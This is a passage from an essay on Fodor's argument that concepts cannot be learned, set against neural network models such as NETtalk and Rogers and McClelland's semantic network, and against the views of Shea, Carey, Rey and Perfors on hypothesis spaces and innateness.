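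So for a while the network distinguishes animals from plants but not canaries from salmon, although its hidden layer began with no such grouping. No single unit need represent "animal". The solution fixes the hidden patterns only up to a rotation, so the distinction may be a direction in the joint activity of many units.

### How far the linear result reaches

The solution assumes that the initial weights are small and random, that the inputs are uncorrelated, and that the steps are small enough for the weights to barely change during one pass through the data. The first assumption matters because, as Saxe and colleagues show, networks with large initial weights can learn the same answers while grouping the items differently in the hidden layer.

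A network doesn't learn a category first just because it is broad. Saxe and colleagues generated data by passing properties down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of change on each branch. In such data, broader distinctions are always stronger. But when they made lower-level categories very different from one another, the distinctions at that level became stronger. They suggest this may help explain why people are often quicker to name something as a bird than as an animal or a robin.

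For readers interested in Fodor, the most serious restriction is that the network is linear. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), reviewing this theory, points out that a linear network can compute only linear functions of its input, however many layers it has. A single layer could compute all of them, so the hidden layer changes the course of learning but not what the network can express. To that extent, the theory doesn't challenge Fodor's 1975 claim.

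Rogers and McClelland's simulation used nonlinear units and went through the same stages, which is some reason to think the explanation carries over to nonlinear networks. Mathematicians have since extended parts of it. *Make Haste Slowly* deals with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, by calculating how modules made of linear networks would train. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026) finds that nonlinear networks with one hidden layer also learn in stages and retain what they learned earlier. In these networks, though, the components already learned affect how the next one develops, whereas in the linear solution each mode grows independently.

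Another recent analysis, *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), gives exact solutions for a network learning two concepts at once. It tracks how abstract the representations become, which roughly means how consistently the network encodes one concept whatever the value of the other. It also cites experiments in which networks whose units have a smooth S-shaped response often learned more abstract representations than networks of ReLU units. The choice of unit can therefore affect what kind of category forms, even with the same training data.

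### Items that share no properties

Rogers thought a second simulation was more relevant to Fodor. He and McClelland kept the original eight items and added three more sets of eight. Each set had its own context units and properties, so items from different sets shared no inputs or outputs, but all the signals passed through the same hidden layers. The pattern of similarities and differences among items was the same in every set, or family, so an item in one family could occupy the same position as an item in another, much as two people can both be the youngest cousin.

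Before training, the items grouped by family when compared by their correct outputs, and different families had nothing in common. After training, the hidden layer tended to group them by position. Items that shared no properties but held the same position in their families had similar representations. The finer distinctions came out imperfectly. Rogers added that the network could use these similarities to generalise, for instance if it learned that the items in one position all had the same name.

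The linear theory doesn't predict this. In Saxe and colleagues' formula for the hidden layer, two items can overlap only if shared properties connect them, directly or through other items. Members of separate families would never overlap if the hidden layer had room for every mode. So the grouping by role must depend on something the theory leaves out, such as nonlinear units or a hidden layer too narrow to keep the families apart. Rogers said the grouping depended on the architecture and on the items starting with similar representations, among other things built in beforehand.

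Earlier in the day, Fodor raised a difficulty that also applies here. He was answering Alison Gopnik, who had identified concepts by their place in a network of causes. He said that two structures with the same shape can be about entirely different things, and that the same issue comes up with connectionism. If rhinoceroses fear mice and trains run over people, you can't tell which case is which from the form of the relation. The items in a role group have this sort of form in common. The grouping may be a real abstraction, but it isn't obvious what property in the world it would be a concept of.

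### A new category or a new combination

Rogers concluded that the network had acquired a structure that does not reduce to the properties it started with. For this purpose, he treated concepts as knowledge structures that support generalisation. The organisers had already classified the model differently. Jesse Snedeker, a psychologist who moderated the symposium with Sourabh Niyogi, had read the participants' papers with a group of colleagues, and they saw three ways to answer Fodor. The first is to call his argument fallacious, either by denying that learning has to test hypotheses or by saying that it yields something not composed of primitives. The second is to keep building concepts out of primitives but improve the primitives, the way they are combined, or the procedure for finding the right combination. The third is to accept the argument and try to explain development without radical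 nativism.

Snedeker said that several participants thought they were denying the argument when their theories actually built the concepts from primitives. Her group counted Rogers and McClelland among the builders, as inventors of a new way to combine primitives.

She seems to be right about the eight-item network. In the linear version, an item's position on the animal–plant scale is a weighted sum of its properties, with weights determined by the data. One of the given units is enough to pick out the animals by itself, because all the animals in the data move and nothing else does. After the talk, Snedeker remarked that the network puts weights on a given set of features, much as prototype theories do. Rogers replied that a prototype stays the same across tasks, while the network's similarities change with the context. For example, two telephones may be alike for making calls but quite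 different as décor. This is a real difference from prototypes, but it makes the network a more flexible way of combining given features, which is how Snedeker's group had described it.

The role groups are harder to fit into her scheme. No list of shared features, weighted or not, could define them, since the members share none. One could still define a group by listing its members, each of which has an input unit. In that sense everything in the hidden layer reduces to the inputs, because its activity is a function of them. But such a list does not explain why the members belong together, and it would not help anyone place an item from a fifth family. Rogers's claim holds if reducing to the initial properties means being definable by properties the members share, but it fails if any function of the inputs counts as a combination of them.

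Snedeker returned to the model in *Reading Semantic Cognition as a theory of concepts* (2008), a commentary on Rogers and McClelland's 2004 book about it, *Semantic Cognition*. The commentary distinguishes two interpretations. If the input and output units stand for concepts, the network gains knowledge but no new concepts. The other interpretation locates the concepts in the hidden layer, where training does create new groupings. Fodor would want an argument for choosing the second interpretation, and the simulations cannot provide one because the network behaves the same way under both.

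McClelland argued in a discussion that a network only appears to need the concept DOG in its hidden layer before it can learn that dogs bark. It can start with a few hidden units with random weights, and training can then develop useful internal representations.

The mathematics supports his account of the mechanism. Psychologists had noticed that their theories of categories were circular, because you need to know which properties matter to tell which items belong, and you need to know which items belong to tell which properties matter. In the linear network, the weights into the hidden layer sort the items and the weights out of it sort the properties, and each set grows in proportion to the other. Saxe and colleagues also calculated how distinct a category must be for the network to learn it at all. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a moderate amount of noise, a category of 40 items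 that tend to share 40 properties is just above the threshold.

Fodor did not dispute the mechanism. He told McClelland that this was pragmatism with a computer, because it explained only how a system comes to map inputs to outputs, not how it comes to think about anything. McClelland answered that the things learned in hidden layers become the things one can think about. Fodor had a separate complaint that statistical clusters do not combine as concepts must, but he also said that nothing in the theory supported McClelland's answer. He was right about that for the two simulations. They show that a grouping nobody put in the hidden layer can form there and affect what the network predicts about new cases. Neither tested McClelland's further belief that people can think with such patterns.

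## Whether learning must be explained by content

A nativist can accept that training builds new groupings, and that no weight update tests a hypothesis, and still agree with Fodor that nobody ever learns a concept. For Fodor, learning requires a rational connection between experience and concept, which is missing when someone acquires a concept from a pill or a blow to the head. As Rule and Piantadosi explain, psychologists must be able to describe this connection in psychological terms, so a brute fact of physics or neurology is not enough. Training seems to involve only brute facts, because the program just does arithmetic on the weights. A network might therefore gain a category it lacked, as a person might from a pill, without learning it.

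The nativist's best reply is probably that learning must be explained by content, since this doesn't dispute any fact about networks. An explanation by content accounts for a change in a mind by showing that the change makes sense given what the mind's states represent. Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, gives the example of someone who opens the refrigerator because she wants an apple and believes there is one inside. The explanation works even if the refrigerator is empty, because it appeals only to what she wants and believes. Some learning can be explained the same way, as when the subject in the "flurg" experiment drops the idea that flurg things are circles because she has just seen a circle that isn't flurg. But when a training program changes a weight from 0.2 to 0.305, neither number is a belief, and the first doesn't represent anything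 that would be a reason for changing to the second.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, argues that Fodor simply assumed that any psychological process leading to a new representation must be explicable by content. Shea thinks it was natural to expect this of learning, because cognitive science has had its main success in explaining behaviour as a series of rational steps between mental representations. But the assumption makes nativism very hard to avoid. If the contents of existing representations must explain every new representation that psychological processes produce, a truly new primitive representation has to come from outside psychology, and the early Fodor classed anything that did as innate.

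Other critics had rejected hypothesis testing without going as far as Shea. In Margolis and Laurence's account of ZEBRA, for example, a learner records what zebras look like, attaches the record to a new mental symbol, and expects zebras to share some hidden nature that explains their looks. The learner needs representations of stripes and manes to set up the symbol, though the symbol isn't built out of them. Shea thinks a new representation can also develop from things that represent nothing.

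### What a distributed representation is distributed over

Shea found the same assumption in an argument Fodor used against connectionism. Connectionists often say that their networks have distributed representations, meaning that a pattern of activity across many units represents something. Fodor asked what these representations are distributed over and saw only two possible answers.

If a concept is represented by a pattern across many units, those units could be neurons or further representations. If they are neurons, connectionism is only a claim about how brains implement thoughts, and an uncontroversial one, since nobody believes that each concept has its own neuron. If they are representations, each unit stands for some small feature and the whole pattern is a complex concept built from those features, which takes connectionists back to the old programme of definitions and prototypes.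 Fodor and his co-authors read the philosopher Paul Churchland in this second way, as holding that every hidden unit represents a complicated microfeature.

Shea answers that the units are neither neurons nor representations. Modellers often say explicitly that a unit need not correspond to a neuron. A unit can carry what Shea calls correlational information, which requires only that its activity changes the probability of something else. Suppose 40 per cent of the sounds in a text are vowels, and a hidden unit with random weights happens to be active for half of the vowels and 40 per cent of the consonants. When the unit is active, the probability of a vowel rises from 40 to about 45 per cent, so the unit carries information about vowels. It also carries information about the next letter, the length of the word and many other things, and all sides agree that this is not enough to make it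 represent any of them.

Even the input units of a network may represent nothing individually. Shea describes a network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell built to classify colours. Its input is the amount of light a colour patch reflects at 12 wavelengths. Each reading is a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, and each of the 96 digits has its own input unit. The first digit of a reading separates bright from dim, but the last only separates odd numbers from even ones, and it is hard to see what that could represent about a colour. The eight digits represent something only when taken together.

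Shea concludes that an explanation of how a trained network works may refer to patterns across the hidden layer, because the patterns have content, while an explanation of how those patterns developed refers to the individual units and what they correlated with. Fodor's dilemma assumes that both explanations must refer to the same items. That would follow if new representations could develop only by rational steps from old ones.

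### How NETtalk came to separate vowels from consonants

Shea's main example is NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it a window of seven letters and trained it to output the sound of the middle one. The other letters help because English spelling is irregular. For example, "brave" and "have" both end in "ave" but have different vowel sounds. Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Most output units stand for features of speech sounds, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes them. The weights began as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3.

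NETtalk trained on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. It began to distinguish vowels from consonants early on, but at first it used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes through the words its speech was intelligible, and after 50 it got 95 per cent of the sounds right. It also got 78 per cent right on another 439 words from the same child, so it had done more than memorise the training words.

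Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined the hidden layer of a network trained on common dictionary words. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they averaged each hidden unit's activity, which gave them 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then used a standard clustering method to group the most similar lists, then the most similar groups, and so on. The last two groups to merge were all the vowels and all the consonants. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most contributed to several regularities.

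Training can build this division from the accidental correlations in the untrained hidden layer, because the weights into and out of a hidden unit strengthen each other, as they do in the linear network. The input units represent letters, but Shea says their role in this is merely causal. The network never defines a vowel as a certain kind of letter string.

A nativist may point to NETtalk's output units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg coded almost every vowel sound with at least one of three units for vowel height (high, medium and low), and these units are off for almost every consonant. "Vowel" is therefore roughly equivalent to "high, medium or low", which looks a lot like GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. Sejnowski and Rosenberg describe the input and output codes they chose as "innate" (their quotation marks), although they add that NETtalk had no knowledge specific to English. This coding makes NETtalk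 a poor example of a new primitive. It weakens Shea's claim about the process less, because the network may not have arrived at the category by combining the three features, even if someone could define it that way.

The nativist could also say that NETtalk's training does make sense in terms of content. Suppose it pronounces the "a" in "brave" like the "a" in "have", is given the correct long vowel, and comes closer to it on the next attempt. It is natural to say that the network changed its answer because it had been wrong. But the correction is only about one letter in one word. It gives no reason to divide all sounds into vowels and consonants, which is the division Shea wants to explain.

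### Two theories of what the patterns represent

Shea also needs to show that the hidden layer represents vowels after training but did not before. There is no agreed theory of what gives a representation its content, so he tries two.

The first is Fodor's own asymmetric dependence theory. Zebras cause people to think ZEBRA, but so does the occasional horse in bad light. ZEBRA still represents zebras, because horses cause it only by being mistaken for zebras. If zebras did not cause ZEBRA, horses would not either, but zebras would still cause it if nobody ever mistook a horse for one. In general, a symbol represents a property when its links to all other properties depend on its link to that one, but not the reverse.

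After NETtalk is trained, certain patterns of activity in its hidden layer correlate with vowels. They also correlate with the shapes of letters, since a long enough list of shapes would pick out the same inputs. Shea argues that the correlation with shapes depends on the correlation with vowels, because the network would never have come to respond to those shapes if tracking vowels had not been a useful step towards the right output. Before training, activity in the hidden layer also correlates with many properties of the input, but Shea sees no reason to think that any of these correlations depends on another in this way.

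This argument seems doubtful because it is about how the network got its weights, whereas the dependence in the horse and zebra case holds between links that exist now. In the trained network, a vowel can affect the hidden layer only through the letter units. If the letters stopped producing the pattern, vowels would stop producing it too, so the present dependence appears to be the opposite of the one Shea needs. Discussing another case, Shea admits that it is unclear how to assess such counterfactuals and therefore hard to reach definite conclusions. Fodor was not firmly committed to the general approach, and once described the claim that content reduces to information as "the most deniable thesis of my bundle".

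The second theory is Shea's own, infotel semantics. On this theory, a state's content depends on how the system uses the state as well as on what causes it. A state correlates with many things, and its content is the one that explains why training or evolution led the system to behave as it does. NETtalk's output units represent speech sounds because the experimenters used them that way when they calculated the error. The vowel patterns in the hidden layer represent vowels because tracking vowels helped the network produce the right sounds. Before training, the hidden layer's states have correlations but no content.

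This verdict is clearer, but it more or less follows from the theory. If a network gets its contents from its training, an untrained hidden layer can't have any. Someone who doubts that NETtalk represents anything would first need a reason to accept the theory. Shea's claim about the start of training is better supported than the claim about the end, since random weights would represent vowels only on an extremely permissive theory.

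### Whether the result fits the experience

If the trained network represents vowels, one can decide whether it learned to do so by asking what it would have represented if its experience had been different.

| Process | What experience contributes | Result of a different experience |
|---|---|---|
| Bump on the head | A physical blow | An unrelated concept, or none |
| Triggering | A signal that switches on a prepared concept | Another prepared concept, or none |
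| Gradient descent | Examples whose regularities shape the weights | A category that suits the other examples |
| Hypothesis testing | Evidence for or against each guess | A different guess survives |

Gradient descent is much more like hypothesis testing than like getting a concept from a bump on the head, because what the network acquires depends on its examples. NETtalk's category suits English because the examples were English, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg note that they could have used any language with the same letters and sounds. Three networks with different random starting weights ended up with completely different final weights but nearly the same groupings, and the main thing they had in common, apart from their design, was the examples.

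Triggering is the more difficult comparison, because a triggered concept can also fit the experience that triggers it. Shea addresses it using John Morton and Mark Johnson's theory of how infants come to recognise faces. Within half an hour of birth, infants prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. This preference seems to be unlearned, and it provides a second system with faces as input. The second system picks up the statistical properties that distinguish one face from another, and eventually the infant can recognise a particular person, say John. Shea says that if this were triggering, it would be an accident that the infant had to meet John to get the concept JOHN. On Morton and Johnson's theory, the infant has to meet John because the information about what he looks like can only come from him.

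Innate machinery may contribute more than Shea's summary suggests. In a 2008 study, Yoichi Sugita had monkeys raised by people in masks, so the monkeys had seen no faces before testing. They could still tell faces apart almost as well as other monkeys. But even an innate ability to tell faces apart would not include information about John. Shea's argument therefore holds for the representation of one individual, though it is weaker for general categories such as FACE, which evolution could have prepared.

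Fitting the experience can't be sufficient for learning. A suntan fits the amount of sun that caused it, but getting a suntan isn't learning. Carey makes a similar point about growth, which depends on experience, at least on eating and moving, but isn't learned. She also says that only some changes in neural connections implement learning. She defines learning as a change in a representation in response to relevant evidence, which excludes suntans and growth. As she notes in her 2014 article, the definition includes cases with no hypotheses, such as an animal's lasting dislike of a food after eating it and then feeling sick. If the vowel patterns are representations, NETtalk meets the definition.

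Carey and Shea disagree about how learning starts. She describes learning as a computation over representations, and concludes that some representations must be innate to provide the first input. He allows that learning can start with bare correlations. For instance, some networks find clusters in their inputs without being given correct answers, and Shea suggests that these clusters are plausibly representations even though the process starts from mere information. Since Carey uses "innate" to mean "not learned", she would have to call the clusters innate if the inputs represented nothing, which would be odd because the clusters depend so closely on the data. She could avoid this by counting the inputs as representations, which is easy enough when they stand for letters.

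They also disagree about whether Carey's own work supports Shea. His commentary on her book, *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content* (2011), suggests that she avoids Fodor's conclusion by tacitly giving up explanation by content. The main case is counting, where Carey holds that children first learn the number words as a list with no numerical meaning and only later work out how the list represents numbers. Carey replies that she isn't sure what philosophers mean by "explanation by content", but she considers this kind of modelling rational because the words already have some meaning from their places in the list and the child checks her guess against further input. Learning to count is learning a skill, so she then asks Shea whether acquiring a skill is explainable by content. If it isn't, exceptions to Fodor's rule are easy to find.

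Her question applies to NETtalk, which acquires a skill through training. A nativist who says that skills can be explained by content needs a reason to exclude NETtalk. A nativist who says they cannot must either deny that people learn to play the violin, or accept that some learning cannot be explained by content and then explain why concepts are different.

### Margolis and Laurence's reply to Fodor

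Margolis and Laurence think Fodor made learning too intellectual. He began with the reasonable idea that learning is rational in some minimal sense. He inferred from this that the learner's observations must be evidence for what she acquires, and then that she must work out how the evidence bears on a hypothesis. They reply that a reliable mechanism may be rational enough, even if the learner never recognises anything as evidence. Someone who has the concepts BLACK and SWAN and sees a black swan for the first time will probably just form the concept BLACK SWAN. She doesn't need to guess that this is the right concept and then look for confirmation.

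Margolis and Laurence don't define learning, but they list three features of typical cases. A mind changes in response to its environment, the system that changes has the function of responding in that way, and the content of the experience is related to the content of what the learner acquires. Training a network clearly has the first feature. It has the second if a function can come from an engineer, since engineers design training programs to improve a network's answers. A blow to the head that happened to improve someone's mind would lack this feature, because skulls don't have the function of improving minds when hit. Whether training has the third is less clear. In their example of memorising a list of numbers, the learner repeats the numbers and links them to famous dates, so content guides the process. NETtalk's final categories match the content of its examples, but on Shea's account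 content does not guide the steps that lead to them.

Fodor objected that learning a theory can cause someone to acquire a concept without learning it. The ancient Greeks who believed that stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens could still think about stars, though their theory was false. He added that someone might acquire a theory, and with it a concept, by being dropped on her head. Margolis and Laurence answer that Fodor claimed concept learning was impossible, and accidental cases of acquiring a concept without learning it can't show that.

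The first part of Fodor's objection is more interesting for networks, because nobody trained NETtalk to separate vowels from consonants. Fodor could say that it learned to pronounce words and merely acquired the category along the way. The category was a by-product, but it developed because it helped the network pronounce words. If a child worked out for herself which letters were vowels while learning to read aloud, most people would say she had learned both.

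Fodor also demanded a definition of learning to replace hypothesis testing. Margolis and Laurence admit that they have none, and they find it ironic that he asks for one after arguing for decades that hardly any words can be defined.

### Fodor's two stages

In 2008 Fodor proposed that people acquire a concept in two stages. First they learn a stereotype, a statistical summary much like a prototype. Then the brain gets from the stereotype to the concept by an automatic process he called "subintentional and subcomputational". Shea reports that Fodor also suggested that innate endowment might determine the geometry of the brain's attractors. An attractor is a state that activity settles into from many starting points, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it is in. Experience would then determine where activity starts, and therefore which attractor it settles into.

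Part of Fodor's account fits the facts about training surprisingly well. NETtalk's vowel patterns could be seen as a statistical summary of experience, so Fodor could say that the network learned a stereotype but never went on to acquire a concept. But he also said that learning requires hypothesis testing. Margolis and Laurence point out that, by his own reasoning, people would then need to have a stereotype before they could learn it. If people can learn stereotypes in some other way, Fodor has to explain why they can't learn concepts that way too. Gradient descent strengthens this objection because it shows how a system can form a statistical summary without testing hypotheses.

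The second stage, in which the brain goes automatically from stereotype to concept, also has problems. Many people's stereotypes of gerbils and hamsters are practically the same, yet people can acquire GERBIL without HAMSTER. Different cultures agree quite closely about the best examples of basic colours but draw the boundaries in different places. If the second stage were automatic, children everywhere should acquire the same colour concepts. Margolis and Laurence conclude that language and culture influence which concepts people acquire, and that this influence must work through psychology.

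Fodor also tried to explain why people acquire the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from giraffes, which is puzzling if no learning is involved. His answer was that being a doorknob consists partly in how things strike minds like ours. Shea doubts that this answer extends to concepts of particular people, since being John does not consist in how John strikes anyone.

### Is the dispute about a word?

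Churchland's *Plato's Camera* (2012) uses "learning" for almost exactly what Fodor excluded. For Churchland, the most basic kind of learning is the gradual adjustment of the connections between neurons. He first explains it with error-correcting algorithms, then replaces these with a rule he considers more realistic for brains, under which neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. Over time, this process turns populations of neurons into maps of a subject, such as how faces differ. He treats applying an existing framework to a new subject, and learning from other people through language, as further levels of learning.

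But gradual adjustment doesn't obviously explain everything people call learning. A bee can find out where the nectar is by watching another bee's dance once. A person may learn where a colleague lives from a single remark, and the obvious explanation appeals to content, since he believes that she lives in that house because she told him so. Fodor's account suits cases like this, while Churchland's suits the slow formation of the categories that such learning relies on.

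Fodor and his critics disagree partly because they use the word "learning" for different things. If learning means hypothesis testing, gradient descent isn't learning, and not much follows about what networks or people can acquire. But Fodor also claimed that concept acquisition is explained by neurology and not by psychology. An explanation of why NETtalk separated vowels from consonants has to mention the spelling and sounds of English as well as the hardware and the training rule. By contrast, if a bump on the head gave someone a concept, the explanation would not have to mention what the concept is about.

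His suggestion about attractors is a factual claim too. If biology fixes the valleys, experience can only determine which one a person ends up in. In a trained network with attractors, the weights determine where the valleys are, so training can move them or make new ones. The agreement among the three NETtalk networks does not show which is true of brains, since all three had the same kind of training.

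## Whether the space of possible weights is an innate hypothesis space

Even if training can move the valleys in a network or make new ones, a nativist can still say that engineers fixed the range of possible landscapes before training began. Rule and Piantadosi give this answer on Fodor's behalf. A network's structure defines a space of possible weight settings, and each setting amounts to a different hypothesis about how to map inputs to outputs. The data determine which setting training reaches, but every setting was available from the start. On this view, a network that comes to separate vowels from consonants has only moved to a part of the space that it could always have occupied.

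Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, makes a similar point about the view that networks build in less than Bayesian models do. A Bayesian modeller has to specify the hypotheses in advance, which looks like building in the answer. A network's designer also fixes a set of hypotheses, by choosing the architecture and the learning rule, but doesn't have to state them.

### What one unit can compute

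Fodor's example GREEN OR TRIANGULAR can make the claim exact. Take a single unit with two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if a shape is green and 0 if it isn't. The second, x₂, is 1 if the shape is triangular and 0 if it isn't. The unit outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b is the bias, an adjustable number that sets how easily the unit turns on.

There are four kinds of shape, and the unit gives a yes or no for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. The unit can compute 14 of them. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) lists eight, the versions of "and" and "or" with each input negated or not. Four more copy or reverse one input, and the other two give the same answer for every shape.

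The two missing functions are "green or triangular but not both", which logicians call exclusive or (XOR), and its negation. To compute XOR, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

- b ≤ 0, to say no to a shape that is neither
- w₁ + b > 0, to say yes to a shape that is only green
- w₂ + b > 0, to say yes to a shape that is only triangular
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, to say no to a green triangle

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both. The same reasoning rules out the negation of XOR. The unit will get at least one of the four kinds of shape wrong, however long it is trained.

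With more inputs, a single unit can compute a smaller share of the possible functions. It can compute 104 of the 256 functions of three inputs, and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four.

Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. One turns on if the shape has at least one of the properties (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0), and the other if it has both (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0). The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a bias of −0.5.

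| Shape | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither green nor triangular | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only triangular | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green triangle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 2022 review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* describes the same trick geometrically. The hidden layer moves the two inputs that should give a yes to the same point, which a straight line can then separate from the others. Reversing the signs in the output unit gives the negation of XOR. For each of the other 14 functions, one hidden unit can compute the answer and the output unit can copy it.

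So this network can compute all 16 functions. The engineer added the last two by choosing a different architecture. Training didn't add them, because some setting of the nine weights and biases already computed them before training began.

### Networks that grow

An obvious way around this is to let the architecture change during learning. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, argue that experience helps direct the growth of the brain's circuits, and compare this to artificial networks that add hidden units as they learn. Such a network could start as a single unit, fail on XOR, and then add the units it needs. Quartz and Sejnowski say that this kind of learner builds its hypothesis space as it learns, instead of searching one defined beforehand.

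An argument from Perfors applies to this proposal. Any explanation of how a new hypothesis gets into the space must mention some rule or process, and everything that process could add makes up a larger space that was there from the beginning. For the growing network, the larger space is everything it could compute with any number of hidden units. The only additions the argument doesn't cover are those that follow no rule, and nobody could explain those.

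This seems right, but it applies to anything that changes in a lawful way. By the same reasoning, every river has an innate space of possible courses, set by the laws of physics. If the space of weights is innate only in this sense, we can infer very little about concepts from that.

Growth could still make a practical difference. Quartz and Sejnowski cite results from 1988 showing that finding the right weights for a fixed network is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This holds even for networks with only three units, if they can have many inputs. The problem becomes manageable if the network can add hidden units. These results are about the hardest cases, and gradient descent often works well on large networks of fixed size. But they show that a function can be in the space without there being any known quick way to find it.

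### Possessed and manifest concepts

The philosopher Georges Rey accepts that children learn concepts but still holds that the concepts are innate. He relies on a distinction, which Carey sets out, between manifest and possessed concepts. A concept is manifest if a mind can use it now, in thinking, inferring and acting. A mind possesses a concept if the concept could become manifest. On this view, an infant already possesses every concept she will ever have, though few are manifest. In *Innate and Learned* (Rey 2014), Rey concludes that learning can increase a child's "functioning psychological expressive power" while leaving unchanged her "semantic expressive power", which he takes to be what Fodor cared about.

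A nativist can apply this to networks and say that the network with two hidden units possesses XOR before training, because some setting of its weights computes it. On this view, training makes XOR manifest.

Carey calls this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty". If possessing a concept only means that development could lead to it, even the most extreme opponent of nativism must agree that newborns possess QUARK and DEMOCRACY, because nobody has ever claimed that people acquire concepts they could not acquire.

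Possessing a category in Rey's sense explains little, as a unit with one input for each letter of the alphabet shows. With positive weights on some letters and negative weights on the rest, the unit can pick out any of 2²⁶ (about 67 million) groups of letters, including the vowels and the group B, K and W. Before training, it possesses both of these categories equally in Rey's sense, so possession can't explain why training on English produces a vowel detector rather than a detector for B, K and W.

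Carey thinks that Rey also makes a stronger claim, that possessed concepts exist in the infant's mind as alternatives waiting for selection. She thinks this claim is false, though not empty, and uses indigo buntings to explain why. Researchers can study which star patterns a nestling could learn as the mark of north. Learning would fail, for example, if the stars were evenly spread or too close together to tell apart, or if the same large patterns recurred across the sky. In this sense there is a space of patterns that the bird could learn. But until it has watched the sky turn, nothing in its mind represents any of them, including the pattern around Polaris. Carey therefore says it is "wildly misleading" to call this space of learnable patterns a hypothesis space.

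Rule and Piantadosi doubt that the bunting is a good case of concept learning. The bird may already have had a concept of the north star and merely found out where the star is. What it learns also serves a single purpose, and it isn't clear that the bird can combine it with other concepts to form thoughts. These doubts are reasonable, but they don't affect Carey's point about the space, because the nestling still doesn't represent the patterns it might have learned.

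Rey's best argument for the stronger claim is about how a learner settles on one concept when many fit the evidence. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which in one version applies to things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green". Rey infers that a learner can settle on one of infinitely many concepts only by confirming a hypothesis she could already express.

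Carey answers with the concept KANGADILE, which applies to things that are kangaroos until 2040 and crocodiles after that. The mechanism that forms concepts of kinds of objects never produces this concept, so a child who sees her first kangaroo doesn't consider it and reject it. Psychologists can investigate why the mechanism works this way. Training works in much the same way. Many functions fit any finite set of examples, and gradient descent arrives at one without comparing it to the rest. The architecture, the initial weights and the learning rule together determine which one. Rey is right that something has to narrow the options, but it needn't be a choice among hypotheses the learner can express.

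### Which space the circularity needs

Perfors distinguishes a latent hypothesis space, which contains everything a system could represent, from an explicit one, which contains what it is considering. Perfors's example is an English typewriter with unlimited paper, which could produce *The Tempest* but not a Vermeer or a poem in Russian. All the documents it could produce form the latent space, and the pages typed so far form the explicit one. People can read, edit or burn only the typed pages.

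Training may not be able to reach every function that the weights can express. Suppose the two hidden units are smooth versions of the ones above, so that gradient descent can train them, and start with identical incoming and outgoing weights. They will always receive the same updates and so act like one unit. A network with one hidden unit cannot compute XOR, so training can never reach it from this starting point, although other settings of the same weights do compute it.

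| | Network with two identical hidden units at the start | Nestling bunting |
|---|---|---|
| What the system could express | 16 functions | Any star pattern it could store |
| What learning can reach | At most 14 functions | The pattern around whatever point the sky turns about |
| Alternatives it represents while learning | None | None |

Fodor's charge of circularity is about hypotheses that the learner represents, such as the guess that flurg things are green. A network would compute XOR with some other weights, but this doesn't mean that any hypothesis it has now includes XOR. Carey makes the same point about people, arguing that if learning is hypothesis testing, the learner can choose only among manifest concepts.

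Fodor claims that learning cannot add to what a system could express. This is true of a network with a fixed architecture, as the 16 functions illustrate, but it doesn't follow that a concept was in the network before training. Perfors calls Fodor's point "true but trivial" if a concept is anything the brain could represent, and thinks it fails if having a concept means being able to use it.

The two claims are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide in a language of thought. Someone who has GREEN, TRIANGULAR and OR can already think that something is green or triangular, without changing her concepts or how she combines them. A network can compute a new function only after its weights change, and changing the weights changes the system that does the representing. For the same reason, the comparison with Python should treat the architecture as the language and a setting of the weights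 as a program. A computer with Python installed doesn't contain every program that someone could write in Python.

Carey thinks the only sensible question about expressive power is what a mind can express with its manifest concepts. Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, similarly measures expressive power by the properties a mind can represent directly. A child may think of razors as the kind of thing Daddy uses on his face every morning. This description picks out razors, but it represents the property of being what Daddy uses, not the property of being a razor. If the child then coins a new mental symbol, RAZOR, for that kind of thing, she can have thoughts she couldn't have before. Weiskopf counts this as an increase in expressive power.

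The hidden weights in a network determine which functions its output unit can compute. Suppose a network has two inputs, "green" and "triangular", and two hidden units. If the hidden units copy the inputs, the output unit can compute 14 functions, but not XOR. If they detect "at least one" and "both", it can compute eight functions, including XOR and its negation. It can no longer compute "green", because shapes that are only green and shapes that are only triangular produce the same hidden-unit outputs. Training the hidden layer can therefore give the output unit functions it lacked and take away others, although the network as a whole could compute the same 16 functions all along.

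Rule and Piantadosi give a similar example for a mind with limited memory. Suppose it can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it cannot express a concept built from six. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can then express the concept by combining the two names. Fodor knew about such limits but set them aside as theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi think this was a mistake, because real learners always have such limits.

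### Possession as a matter of degree

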